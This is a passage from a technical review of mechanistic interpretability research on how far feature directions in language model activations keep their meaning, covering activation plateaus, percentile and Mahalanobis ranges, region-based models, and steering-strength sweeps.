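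They built their main set of directions from contrasting prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". The 33 directions covered 14 concepts, ten natural languages and nine programming languages. They kept the 318 pairs of directions with little overlap. They also tested autoencoder directions and directions from MELBO, a method that searches for vectors with a large effect on later layers. The controls were random directions, principal components of the activations (the directions along which they vary most), and averaged differences between randomly paired activations. These averaged differences resemble the contrastive directions but lack a shared concept.

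| Directions | Mean $p$ | 95% interval | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrasting prompts | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 2.30 |
| Autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 2.19 |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 2.16 |
| Averaged random differences | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 2.02 |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 1.97 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 2.02 |

The contrastive directions also gave $p$ above 2 in five other models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, one each from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Aya and Yi families. Mean $p$ stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 when the researchers changed the layer, response measure, threshold or source of text. When they gradually rotated the directions towards random ones, $p$ fell from about 2.4 to 2.0.

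The effect is consistent but small. At $p = 2.3$, a perturbation along an even mixture has to be only about 5% larger than one along a pure direction to have the same effect. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim think the true value of $p$ is higher, because their directions only approximate the model's features. In a small denoising network with known features, $p$ was between 3 and 3.4, but it fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 when they used directions with a cosine of about 0.8 to the true ones. They don't rely much on these exact values because the network had two layers and an unusual activation function.

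For a single pair, $p$ can also exceed 2 without any thresholds. If the later layers were linear and the effects of two equally strong directions had a cosine of −0.1, an even mixture would need 5% more push than if the effects were orthogonal, and the fit would give a $p$ of about 2.4. Effects that reinforce each other would instead give a $p$ below 2. For most of the concepts, the choice of which end of the direction counts as positive is arbitrary, so there is no obvious reason for cancellation to be more common than reinforcement. The controls' averages near 2 also count against a general bias toward cancellation.

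If the result is right, the reader's explanation of the 2024 plateaus doesn't fully account for it, because linear read-outs alone would make some directions more sensitive than others but still give $p = 2$. The result doesn't establish superposition, because a network with orthogonal features and a separate threshold for each would also give a $p$ above 2. A high $p$ doesn't identify a feature either. In preliminary searches for directions that maximise $p$, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found some that didn't otherwise behave like features.

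They mention other possible reasons for plateaus. Training may have made the model robust, or real activations may lie on a lower-dimensional surface, with later layers moving any activation that is off the surface back onto it.

### Activations assembled from features

If an activation is just a sum of features, a list of features and their strengths should be enough to build a realistic one. Giglemiani and colleagues tried this in GPT-2 small. They took the autoencoder features active in a real activation, replaced each with another feature that was active about as often, and kept the original strengths. A more careful version also matched the original angles between the strongest feature and the others.

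The careful versions worked well as targets. When the researchers moved a real activation towards one of them, the output changed fastest at step 43 on average, compared with step 41 for real targets and step 52 for random ones. But the careful versions did badly as starting points. Pushes away from them changed the output sooner than pushes away from real activations, and their plateaus were about as weak as those around random vectors. The simpler versions did even worse. Errors in the autoencoder's reconstruction accounted for very little of the gap.

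This is a problem for any validity range that consists of one interval per feature. The synthetic activations used feature strengths from a real activation, but the later layers did not respond to them as they would to a real one. The test isn't decisive, because each strength was taken from a different feature and may have been unusual for the feature it was given to. But it suggests that the combination of features matters as well as their individual strengths.

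Finlayson and colleagues found a different contrast between real and synthetic activations in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. They drew circles around the origin through an activation and measured how much the later layers stretched or compressed each part. Real activations lay in compressed zones, which they call basins, and so did synthetic ones, which were random vectors with the same mean and covariance. On circles through two activations, real pairs had a strongly stretched barrier between them, whereas synthetic pairs generally shared a basin. The height of the barrier distinguished real pairs from synthetic ones with a score of 0.938 to 0.996, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. So a synthetic activation in these models can have something like a plateau around it, but the model generally doesn't separate two synthetic activations the way it separates two real ones.

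### Why a plateau is not a validity range

A plateau shows where a change has little effect, but not where a direction keeps its meaning. In the correcting step $g$ above, raising a feature's reading from 0 to 0.2 has no effect because the network still treats the feature as absent, and neither does raising it from 0.8 to 5, because the network already treats it as present. Raising the reading makes a difference only between 0.25 and 0.75. A wide plateau could therefore mean that the direction has no influence yet, or that it has had all the influence it can.

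Some evidence suggests that real features behave like this. Giglemiani and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Jack Lindsey that removing an autoencoder feature affected a model much more than doubling it, although both move the activation by the same distance. With $g$, lowering a reading from 1 to 0 changes the output, while raising it to 2 doesn't.

A direction can keep its meaning when an activation leaves a plateau, and leaving the plateau may be what makes that meaning appear in the output. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotated activations by 30° towards the poverty end of their wealth direction, Gemma-2-9B continued a neutral sentence by describing a man too poor to buy food. Finding where a direction's interpretation fails requires examining what the output changes to as well as how much it changes.

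Finlayson and colleagues turned activations from English text towards Chinese and recorded the model's most likely next token. It was usually English in the first basin and Chinese in the next. They then used the basins to choose a steering strength for each token, aiming for the most compressed point of the neighbouring basin. On web text not used for tuning, the model's top choice was Chinese 77.9% of the time, compared with 74.8% for the best fixed strength. The gain is modest, but the method predicted the best steering strength from the response of the middle layers, without using the output. Language is an easy case because a single token usually shows whether the direction has had the effect its name suggests. This would be harder to check for a direction such as honesty.

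Most of these experiments also don't vary the activation's length. If an activation of length 100 turns by 40° towards a perpendicular direction, its projection is 64 on the new direction and 77 on the original one. The projection can't exceed 100 at any angle, so rotation can't show what happens at projections several times the activation's length. Finlayson and colleagues chose circles partly because straight lines had proved difficult. Far along a line, a layer added nearly the same vector whatever the input's length, as one would expect when the layer reads only a normalised version of the input.

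Heimersheim and Mendel also tried straight pushes, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found $p$ above 2 with them as well. But a straight push changes the activation's angle and length together. Adding a perpendicular vector that turns an activation by 40° also makes it 31% longer. One could test length separately by scaling the whole activation and then repeating the rotation test. The MLPs produce the plateaus, and their output has less effect on a longer residual stream vector, so a much longer activation should receive less correction, and its plateau should fade even if its direction is ordinary.

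## Ranges defined by the activations seen in data

The simplest way to set a validity range for a feature direction is to run a large, ordinary dataset through the model, project every activation onto the direction, and take an interval such as the 1st to the 99th percentile. Researchers can do this without interventions and before seeing the interpretation fail. But percentiles only measure how common a projection is. The direction's meaning may change inside the interval, stay the same outside it, or depend on the activations of other features.

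### Computing a percentile range

A 1st-to-99th percentile interval excludes 2% of the tokens used to compute it. If a monitor checked 100 directions whose projections vary independently, 87% of ordinary tokens would fall outside at least one interval. With 1,000 such directions, keeping the share of tokens outside at least one interval at 2% would require each interval to exclude only about one token in 50,000.

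Rare features need a further adjustment. In a small one-layer transformer, Anthropic researchers found an autoencoder feature for Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens. Of the tokens where the feature was active, 81% were Arabic, so it was active on at most about 0.16% of all tokens. Its 99th percentile over all tokens is zero, so a range that ends there would treat every nonzero activation as abnormal. Taking percentiles only over tokens where the feature is active solves this. A raw projection usually isn't zero even when the feature is absent, because other features interfere with it, so the 99th percentile of a rare feature's projection may mostly measure interference.

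### Interpretations that hold for one dataset

Anyone who uses a percentile range assumes that the direction has a single meaning within it. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that this assumption can be wrong even on ordinary text. They ran 624,712 sentences from four datasets through BERT, an early transformer language model, and looked at the sentences that most activated individual neurons in its last layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question-and-answer site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from a set of Wikipedia passages described events and gave their dates, and those from novels described characters taking out documents and other objects.

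Two annotators examined sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set held a neuron's top sentences or a random sample. Both found a pattern for 80% of the neurons, compared with 14% of the random samples. Across the four datasets, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average. Random directions produced patterns about as often as neurons did (82%), so a clear theme among a direction's top examples is not evidence that the network uses that direction.

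Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute most of this to the arrangement of BERT's activations. Sentences with similar content lie close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to resemble one another. Each dataset also occupies its own part of the space, so the furthest sentences come from a different neighbourhood each time. They distinguish three kinds of concept:

- A global concept becomes more common along a direction from any starting point.
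- A dataset-level concept does so only in the part of the space that one dataset occupies.
- A local concept forms a cluster but has no direction.

To look for global concepts, they split each dataset into five bands by each neuron's activation, then checked whether the frequency of each of 915 words rose or fell steadily across the bands. Within one dataset, 23% to 30% of the neuron–word pairs showed a steady trend, against 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% did so in all four datasets, but that is still far above chance for four datasets at once, so some global directions seem to exist. Sampling noise probably hid others, since a word needed to appear only 100 times in each dataset to be included.

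A neuron's activation interval wouldn't necessarily reveal that its meaning had changed between datasets. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the ten highest activations for a neuron in two datasets, the ranges overlapped in 38% of cases. The vectors differed in their values for other neurons. Vector length doesn't explain the change of meaning, because most vectors had a length of about 14 and the top sentences were generally the same after normalisation.

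### Specificity at different activation levels

BERT's neurons may be poor candidates for features. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) tested four features, each a direction that an autoencoder had found in Claude 3 Sonnet. For each feature, they took about 1,000 activations from across its range and had Claude 3 Opus rate how well the text matched the feature's description. The text matched well at all of the strongest activations, but less reliably at weaker ones. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature also responded weakly to other bridges and tourist attractions.

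In the one-layer model, 25% of tokens were Arabic when the Arabic feature was barely active, compared with 98% when its activation was above 5. A percentile range computed over active tokens cuts off only the weakest 1%, so it would include many of the unreliable weak activations. A better lower limit would be the activation level at which specificity, the share of cases in which the concept is present, reaches a chosen value such as 90%.

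Templeton and colleagues offer several explanations for the drop at low levels. A weak activation may represent low confidence, or the feature may respond to related ideas. The autoencoder may have separated the features badly, other features may interfere, or the researchers' description may be slightly wrong. The lower limit depends on which explanation is right, because the direction keeps its original meaning at low levels if weak activations represent low confidence, but not if they come from interference. The researchers chose the four features for being easy to interpret, so others may be less specific.

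Some researchers worry less about weak activations because strong ones affect the model's behaviour most. In the discussion of *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, one participant agreed that researchers shouldn't interpret features by their maximum activation, but argued that magnitude matters and that removing the smaller activations has downstream effects. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, by Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, considers more than whether a unit is on or off. It scores how well a unit's distribution of activations separates one concept from another, and compares autoencoders with their base models.

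Specificity also doesn't measure how often a feature is inactive when its concept is present. Anthropic studied this separately as sensitivity, the chance that a feature is active when its concept is present, and found some evidence that several features each cover part of a broad topic. The Arabic feature was inactive on some instances of the prefix "al-", where a different Arabic feature was active. A projection below the lower limit therefore doesn't show that the concept is absent.

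### Networks that store content in magnitude

In all these cases, a larger activation was supposed to mean more of the same thing, or more evidence for it. The recurrent networks mentioned earlier, which store position in onion-like shells, break this assumption. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained gated recurrent units (GRUs) to repeat up to nine random tokens drawn from 30 symbols. A GRU reads a sequence one token at a time and updates a single state vector.

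The smallest networks gradually closed the gates that let new tokens into the state, so each token went in at a smaller scale than the one before. Suppose the first token has a scale of 1, the second has a scale of 0.1, and the directions for tokens A and B are at right angles. The sequence AB then gives projections of 1 on A and 0.1 on B, while BA gives 0.1 on A and 1 on B. The sequence AA gives 1.1 on A. Multiplying a projection of 0.1 by ten would move the token from second place to first. A percentile range from 0 to 1.1 would include all these values without distinguishing between them.

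The network reads the sequence back by identifying the token with the largest scale, subtracting it and moving on to the next. To test this account, Csordás and colleagues tried to replace one token in the stored sequence by adding

$$s_j \odot (E_{\text{new}} - E_{\text{old}}),$$

where $E$ is a learned vector for each token and $s_j$ is a scale that depends on its position $j$. They compared this with replacing a linear subspace assigned to one position, or to a pair of neighbouring tokens. The table gives the percentage of edited sequences that came out correctly.

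| Size of the state | Subspace per position | Subspace per pair | Scale per position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0 | 1 | 83 |
| 64 | 0 | 1 | 87 |
| 128 | 1 | 54 | 89 |
| 256 | 18 | 97 | 91 |
| 512 | 91 | 100 | 95 |
| 1,024 | 100 | 100 | 94 |

Giving each combination of 30 symbols and nine positions its own direction would take 270 directions, whereas storing position by scale takes only 30. The larger networks had room for separate subspaces and used them. Scale-based edits also worked in those networks, so their success doesn't prove that magnitude is the only code. The evidence that it is the only code in the small networks is that both linear alternatives failed there.

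A newer experiment suggests that direction and magnitude can change together. *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (Momeni, Fried and colleagues, 2026) studied a recurrent network that had learned to repeat 30,000 English words. As in the onion account, each successive speech sound changed the network's state by a smaller amount, but the direction for the same sound also rotated at later positions. When the researchers edited a real word into a made-up one, a formula with both shrinking scale and rotation gave the right result 72% of the time, compared with 63% for the onion formula. In that network, a fixed direction for a sound would gradually stop matching it at later positions, even with the right scale for each position.

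Both studies used small recurrent networks and repetition tasks. Csordás and colleagues suspect that transformers could learn similar codes, because they store many features in a relatively small residual stream, but their study didn't test this. Normalisation would remove a code based on the length of the whole vector, but not one based on the relative sizes of its components, such as the difference between (1, 0.1) and (0.1, 1).

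### Separate intervals and joint ranges

Even if each feature has one meaning throughout its interval, a combination of values within those intervals can be abnormal. Suppose one feature tracks French text and another tracks accented letters, and their projections have a correlation of 0.9. If the projections are jointly normal and standardized to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the 1st-to-99th percentile interval for each feature is −2.33 to 2.33.

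The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point is from the average, taking the correlations into account. For an activation $h$ with average $\mu$ and covariance matrix $C$, it is $D = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top C^{-1}(h-\mu)}$. For two standardised features $x$ and $y$ with correlation $\rho$, this becomes

$$D^2 = \frac{x^2 - 2\rho xy + y^2}{1-\rho^2}.$$

A limit of $D = 2.80$ contains 98% of ordinary points.

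| French, accents | Inside both intervals? | Mahalanobis distance | Share of ordinary points at least this far out |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | Yes | 2.05 | 12% |
| (2.5, 2.5) | No | 2.56 | 3.7% |
| (1, −1) | Yes | 4.47 | 0.005% |
| (2, −2) | Yes | 8.94 | About 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ |

The two methods give different results for three of the four points. The separate intervals exclude (2.5, 2.5), although the features are rising together as usual, and include (2, −2), which should practically never occur. They also include (1, −1), which is very unusual even though each feature is only one standard deviation from its average. But (1, −1) could also come from French typed on a keyboard without accents. The feature directions may still have their usual meanings, so a large Mahalanobis distance shows only that the combination is rare.

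Computing the distance over a whole activation vector also makes it less sensitive to any single feature. For a normal distribution in 4,096 dimensions, $D^2$ has a mean of 4,096 and a standard deviation of about 91. Moving an activation from the mean to eight standard deviations along one direction that is uncorrelated with the others adds 64 to $D^2$, which is less than the standard deviation of $D^2$. The whole-vector distance can therefore miss an extreme value that an interval for that direction would catch, so a monitor may need both.

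A covariance matrix of this size also has about 8.4 million separate entries to estimate. And a single average and covariance may describe the data badly. If activations from French and English text form separate clusters, a point halfway between them could be close to the overall average but unlike any real activation.

### From directions to regions

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, address this by fitting many small normal distributions to the residual stream instead of one large one. Their method, a mixture of factor analysers, describes an activation in region $k$ as

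$$h = \mu_k + W_k z + \epsilon,$$

where $\mu_k$ is the region's centre, the columns of $W_k$ are its main directions of variation, $z$ says how far the activation lies along each, and $\epsilon$ is noise. Each region has ten such directions, so it needs far fewer numbers than a full covariance matrix. The researchers fitted mixtures with 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions to 100 million activations from each of two layers in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

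Some regions covered a broad topic such as film genres, and others covered a single word such as "National". In the "National" region, one local direction made words about sport more likely, and another did the same for words about committees and congresses. Larger themes spread over several regions. Of 670 regions examined, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours.

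Shafran and colleagues also compared the mixtures with autoencoders. They split each activation into parts and measured the share of the parts' total length that came from interpretable parts. The average was 96% for the mixtures and 29% for the autoencoders. The gap is partly due to differences in how interpretability was tested. For the local part of a mixture, annotators judged whether the activation's nearest neighbours shared a concept, whereas an autoencoder feature counted as interpretable if its published description fitted the text. An autoencoder also splits an activation into many more parts, so it has more chances to include one that seems irrelevant.

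Tests that change the model's answers provide stronger evidence. In one benchmark, a method must find and edit the part of an activation that represents a particular variable. When the variable was the continent of a place, the mixture scored 85.7% on Gemma, compared with 71.7% for an autoencoder and 84.2% for a strong supervised method. When it was the position of the right option in a multiple-choice question, the mixture scored 80.2%, compared with 64.9% and 92.0%. Using only the regions' centres barely changed the continent score but cut the multiple-choice score to 39%, so the position within a region can matter as well as the region itself.

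A fitted mixture also provides a joint range, because it assigns a probability density to every activation. Researchers could flag an activation whose density is lower than that of, say, 99% of ordinary ones. Region membership is unsuitable for this, because the membership probabilities add up to one even for an activation far from every region. For two one-dimensional regions centred on 0 and 10, each with a standard deviation of 1, an activation of 30 belongs to the second with a probability of almost exactly 1, although it's 20 standard deviations from the centre. This resembles the overconfidence that Hein and colleagues found in ReLU classifiers. Shafran and colleagues evaluated the regions for interpretation, localisation and steering, but not as limits beyond which meanings fail.

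Fel, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, propose a different kind of region for vision transformers. They first trained an autoencoder on the activations of DINOv2, a model that learns from images without labels, and found 32,000 concepts. The autoencoder's reconstructions explained more than 88% of the variation in the activations. Several findings didn't fit the picture of sparse, nearly orthogonal directions. More pairs of concepts had strongly similar directions than in random sets of directions or sets optimised to keep them apart, and some pairs pointed in opposite directions. A few concepts that encoded position in the image were weakly active almost everywhere.

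Their alternative, the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis, describes an activation as a sum of mixtures. An image patch might combine "rabbit" from a set of animals, "brown" from a set of colours and "fluffy" from a set of textures. Within each set, the weights are non-negative and add up to one, so the mixture stays inside the region whose corners are the set's examples. The hypothesis is named after the Minkowski sum, which is the set of all points one can reach by adding one point from each of several regions.

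Attention produces this kind of sum. Each attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors computed from the tokens, and the model adds up the heads' outputs. If $v_{ij}$ is the contribution head $i$ would make by attending only to token $j$, the projection of the total on a direction $\hat{d}$ is at most

$$\sum_i \max_j \, \hat{d}\cdot v_{ij}.$$

If one head's available projections are 1 and 3 and another's are 2 and 5, their total must lie between 3 and 8. This upper limit on scale doesn't depend on percentiles, but it applies only to what one attention layer adds for one input. Another input can supply different vectors, and the MLPs and the existing residual stream also contribute.

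Fel and colleagues present this as a working hypothesis. Their findings about the dictionary are evidence against nearly orthogonal features, but they do not directly support bounded ones, since correlated directions could also extend without limit. The hypothesis would have better support if concepts stopped growing at the predicted corners and if moving an activation past a corner changed its meaning.

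### The reply from the linear view

Someone who thinks features are directions can accept much of this evidence. Olah's 2024 definition already allowed multidimensional features, in which each point corresponds to a ray from zero. He described such a feature as a continuous collection of one-dimensional features, and thought most interpretability methods could adapt to it with little change. A researcher looking for one property chosen in advance would still find a direction.

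On this view, a cluster of neighbouring regions about emotions could be one multidimensional feature, and Shafran and colleagues' local directions could be ways of moving across it. Olah also allowed the zero point to be somewhere other than the origin, but he had in mind one zero point for all features, while the mixture gives each region its own centre and directions. One could test the difference by adding the same vector to activations in many regions. If it usually had the same effect, global directions would be a good description. If the effect depended on the region, a direction's validity range would have to specify the regions where it applies as well as an interval of scales.

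Some autoencoder features show a generality that BERT's neurons lacked. When Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet a sentence about the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, the bridge feature had the highest average activation in every case. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although they had trained the autoencoder only on text. This is evidence against a purely local meaning, at least for this feature, which they had chosen for its clarity.

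The onion networks are harder to accommodate, because scaling a vector in them changes its content. Olah accepted that representations of this kind would reopen many basic questions. For now, a defender can point out that only the smallest GRUs depended on such representations.

### The reference data and rare extremes

Any range drawn from data depends on which data one uses, even if it is based on an apparently simple measure such as specificity. In the one-layer model, when the Arabic feature was barely active, the token was Arabic 25% of the time, in data where 0.13% of tokens were Arabic. If the feature responds to Arabic and non-Arabic tokens in the same way in other datasets, the token would be Arabic 97% of the time at the same weak activation in a dataset that is 10% Arabic. If only one token in a million were Arabic, the token would be Arabic less than 4% of the time even at activations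 above 5. A lower limit set at 90% specificity would therefore differ between datasets for the same network.

Many features have too few active cases to estimate a range. Of the 34 million features in the largest autoencoder that Templeton and colleagues trained, about 65% were never active on a sample of 10 million tokens. Many of these are probably failures of training rather than features for rare concepts, but a sample of that size isn't enough to distinguish the two. A working feature that is active once in 100,000 tokens would have about 100 active cases in the sample, so its 99th percentile would depend on the one or two highest activations.

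Unusual but legitimate inputs also collect at the upper end. In the Quora data, Bolukbasi and colleagues ranked sentences by their average distance from all the others. The most distant 1% filled 48% of the places in the neurons' top-ten lists. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric, with several nested quotation marks, appeared in 56 of the lists. Such sentences would exceed many intervals even though nothing is wrong with them. Leaving out the most distant 1%, or even 10%, did not remove the illusion, so trimming the extremes doesn't make the remaining range more consistent in meaning.

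Trimming also removes the examples that researchers usually use to name features. The top ten of the 164,246 Quora sentences are 0.006% of the data, so an interval that ends at the 99th percentile excludes all ten sentences behind a neuron's interpretation. Autoencoder features are most specific in this excluded part. Activation capping limits projections at a threshold taken from their usual range, and that threshold therefore isn't necessarily the point where the meaning fails.

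One could check this for a given feature by labelling the tokens whose activations exceed its 99th percentile and measuring specificity on those tokens alone. If specificity stays high, the upper limit is at a higher activation, possibly above the largest in the data. Researchers can't locate a limit above that maximum from the data, so they have to clamp the feature to higher values to look for it.

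## What steering experiments show about scales beyond the normal range

Researchers push activations beyond their recorded range in two main ways. One is the additive steering described earlier,

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v,$$

which moves every token by the same amount. The other is clamping, which fixes the projection on a direction at a chosen value $t$:

$$h \leftarrow h + (t - \hat{d}\cdot h)\,\hat{d}.$$

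If two tokens have projections of 3 and 10, adding 5 gives 8 and 15, while clamping at 8 sets both to 8. When researchers clamp an autoencoder feature, they fix its activation instead of the raw projection.

A sweep repeats the intervention at many strengths. If the generated text expresses the concept only up to some strength, that strength may be the upper end of the direction's validity range, but strong steering can also change the text for other reasons.

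The Golden Gate Bridge experiment was one of several early demonstrations of clamping that Anthropic published in 2024. Templeton and colleagues chose the strengths by hand, such as five times the highest recorded activation for a feature about transport infrastructure, so the examples don't show where each effect began or failed. That October, Anthropic researchers varied the strength systematically in *Evaluating Feature Steering*, using features related to social bias. They found a middle range in which steering changed the model's answers without much loss of general ability. Steering beyond that range reduced general ability, sometimes until the model was unusable. In 2026, researchers tried to explain why such a range exists and what limits it.

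### Why most tokens become likelier and then fade

Taimeskhanov and colleagues analysed steering in a simplified language model. Its vocabulary is divided into concepts that share no tokens, and each context (the text so far) belongs to one concept. A token is more likely after contexts of its own concept than after contexts of other concepts. Each context has a vector that training can set freely. The model multiplies this vector by a matrix to get the scores for the next token, with no layers in between. They also assume that the model has learned the probabilities in its training data exactly.

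The steering vector $v$ is the average vector of some contexts from the target concept minus the average of an equal number of other contexts. Steering then changes the probability of token $z$ from $p(z)$ to

$$p_\alpha(z) = \frac{p(z)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{z'} p(z')\,e^{\alpha M(z')}}.$$

The log-odds $M(z)$ measure how much likelier $z$ is in the first group of contexts than in the second, averaged on a logarithmic scale. They are positive for every token of the target concept and zero or negative for every other token. The slope of the new probability is

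$$\frac{d p_\alpha(z)}{d\alpha} = p_\alpha(z)\,\big(M(z) - \bar{M}(\alpha)\big),$$

where $\bar{M}(\alpha)$ is the average of $M$ under the steered probabilities. Steering shifts probability towards tokens with high log-odds, so this average keeps rising. A token gains while its own log-odds are above the average and loses once the average has overtaken them. Every token therefore rises to a single peak and then falls, apart from those with the highest log-odds, which always rise, and those with the lowest, which always fall. Tokens outside the target concept peak at lower strengths than those inside it.

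Here is an invented case with four tokens, steered towards joy:

| $\alpha$ | "ecstatic" ($M=2$) | "happy" ($M=1$) | "table" ($M=0$) | "gloomy" ($M=-1$) | Both joy tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 9% | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 1 | 7% | 24% | 58% | 11% | 31% |
| 2 | 29% | 36% | 32% | 2% | 65% |
| 3 | 62% | 28% | 9% | 0.2% | 90% |
| 4 | 84% | 14% | 2% | 0.02% | 98% |

The probability of "table" peaks at 63% when $\alpha$ is about 0.45, and that of "happy" peaks at 36% when $\alpha$ is about 2.1. Someone who tracked only "happy" might conclude that the direction stops meaning joy soon after $\alpha = 2$, although the combined probability of the joy tokens is still rising.

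Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the target concept's total probability keeps rising as steering strength increases. They also describe the curve as a sigmoid, or S-shape, if the strength axis can be stretched. This is a weaker result, because any smooth curve that rises between 0 and 1 becomes a sigmoid under a suitable stretch.

The probability of an unrelated concept approaches zero at very large steering strengths in either direction if the concept contains none of the tokens with the highest or lowest log-odds, as with "table" in the example. The paper's prose describes this as a return to the unsteered value, but the theorem and its proof give a limit of zero.

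The last of the three theorems concerns the model's cross-entropy on its training data. For small $\alpha$, it rises by approximately

$$\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\sum_j \pi_j\,\mathrm{Var}_j(M),$$

where $\pi_j$ is how often context $j$ occurs and $\mathrm{Var}_j(M)$ is the variance of the log-odds over the next tokens in that context. In the four-token example the variance is 0.39, so the error rises by about $0.2\alpha^2$, and doubling a small strength quadruples the damage. There is no term proportional to $\alpha$ because a perfectly trained model already has the lowest possible error. Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering always harms overall performance.

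These effects occur in a model with no later layers that could change what the direction means, so individual tokens can rise and fall without any loss of meaning. But the target concept rises steadily because the model leaves out thresholds and normalisation, so the model can't be used to find the scale at which a real direction would fail.

### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues then steered eleven transformers, from a one-layer GPT with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 with 8 billion. They used twelve concepts, including joy, evil, lying and mathematics. To build each vector, they had Gemma 3 12B write 500 texts expressing the concept and averaged the activations on those texts. They usually then subtracted the average for 500 texts that the steered model had written when given an empty prompt.

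The token curves track the eight most likely tokens at a steering strength of 200. With steering in middle layers, most of these tokens rose and fell as predicted, while a few kept rising. For joy, the most likely tokens at that strength included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter". These results are good evidence for the shape of the curves, although choosing tokens that are likely at 200 leaves out most tokens that fade early. With steering in early layers, the curves matched the prediction less closely and fewer of the tokens were related to the concept.

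Cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text rose as the steering strength moved slightly away from zero in either direction, as expected. The levelling off at large strengths described earlier doesn't occur in the simplified model, where the error keeps growing roughly in proportion to the strength because nothing limits the scores.

The results for whole concepts were less consistent. At each strength, the researchers sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts and had Gemma 3 12B judge whether the concept was present. Most curves were roughly S-shaped, but the researchers describe the prediction as only "more often true than false" in the additional tests. Steering at early layers gave erratic curves, and the curves for lying were less clean than those for joy. In some cases the most likely token was a hyphen or a full stop, and the text degenerated into punctuation.

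Other irregularities came from the judge. When the researchers steered Gemma 3 1B towards evil, the concept seemed to appear at low strengths, disappear and then return. The judge had counted words such as "cold" and "sad" in the low-strength texts as evil, because its instructions accepted any related word, even in text that made no sense. A stricter prompt with examples of near misses removed most of the false peak at low strengths. Without that prompt, a reader could have mistaken the dip after the peak for the end of the direction's validity range.

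### The activation-manifold account

*Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures a model's tendency towards a concept, called preference, separately from its ability to produce a usable answer, called utility. Each question has two prepared answers, one expressing the concept and one expressing its opposite, such as a glowing and a damning restaurant review. Preference is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the model gives to the two answers. Utility is the log-odds of their combined probability.

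Steering experiments on Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B covered psychopathic traits, power-seeking and ten concepts from the AxBench steering benchmark. Preference rose in a nearly straight line at small steering strengths, then the curve bent and eventually flattened. Utility was highest near zero strength and fell on both sides until it also leveled off. Fine-tuning the weights and scaling the resulting change gave similar curves.

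Their explanation rests on two assumptions. One is that a layer's activations stay close to a low-dimensional set, the activation manifold, on inputs that the model handles well. The other is that the later layers decode an activation less reliably the further it lies from this set. Average reliability at strength $m$ is the validity-decay factor, which they model for positive $m$ as

$$D(m) = \left(1 + \frac{(m - m_+)^2}{L_+}\right)^{-p_+}.$$

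Here $m_+$ is where the steered path meets the manifold, $L_+$ controls how far it can move before validity drops, and $p_+$ controls how quickly it drops after that. Negative strengths have their own three values. Preference and utility are then

$$\text{preference} = (a m + \beta)\,D(m) + b, \qquad \text{utility} = \beta_u\,D_u(m) + b_u.$$

Steering adds directly to preference through $am$, but affects utility only through the decay. With $a = 1$, $L_+ = 100$, $p_+ = 1$ and the other constants at zero, preference is 4.0 at $m = 5$, peaks at 5.0 at $m = 10$, and returns to 4.0 at $m = 20$. Validity falls from 0.8 at $m = 5$ to 0.2 at $m = 20$, so the same preference score can come from a mild intervention or a destructive one.

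This account comes closer than the others to giving a formula for the validity range. The curves explain more than 95% of the variation in most settings, but each preference curve has up to nine adjustable parameters, and a smooth curve that bends and flattens is easy to fit with that many. The harder test was to fit the curves on training questions and use them to predict results on the test questions. For steering vectors, the preference curves then had an $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.99 in 17 of 18 cases and −0.14 in the other, which is worse than always predicting the average. For the fine-tuned weights, $R^2$ was negative in all four AxBench cases and as low as −12, although that test set had only eight examples per concept.

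None of these fits tests the manifold itself, because Xu and colleagues inferred $D$ from the output curves and did not measure how far activations were from the manifold. They also fitted separate decay factors for preference and utility. If decay reflects how well the later layers can decode an activation, the factor fitted to utility should also predict where the preference curve bends. One could check this with the existing data.

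Normalisation could also explain the shape of the curves. It limits a steering vector's share of the activation, so the probabilities of the two prepared answers must settle at fixed values as the strength grows. Both curves would therefore flatten in a transformer whether or not its activations lay near a manifold. One could test between the two explanations by comparing vectors that turn the activation by the same angle but take it to different distances from ordinary activations. If the manifold account is right, the more distant activations should do more damage.

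Utility is also a narrow measure, because a good review from a steered model counts as a failure if it resembles neither prepared answer. Utility can rise even when the model hasn't improved. Xu and colleagues found that a little steering sometimes increased utility, and they suggest that the original activation was slightly off the manifold. The vector may instead have made the style of both prepared answers more likely. Neither explanation has to contradict the theorem on cross-entropy, which assumes perfect training and measures error over all the training text.

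### How steered text breaks down

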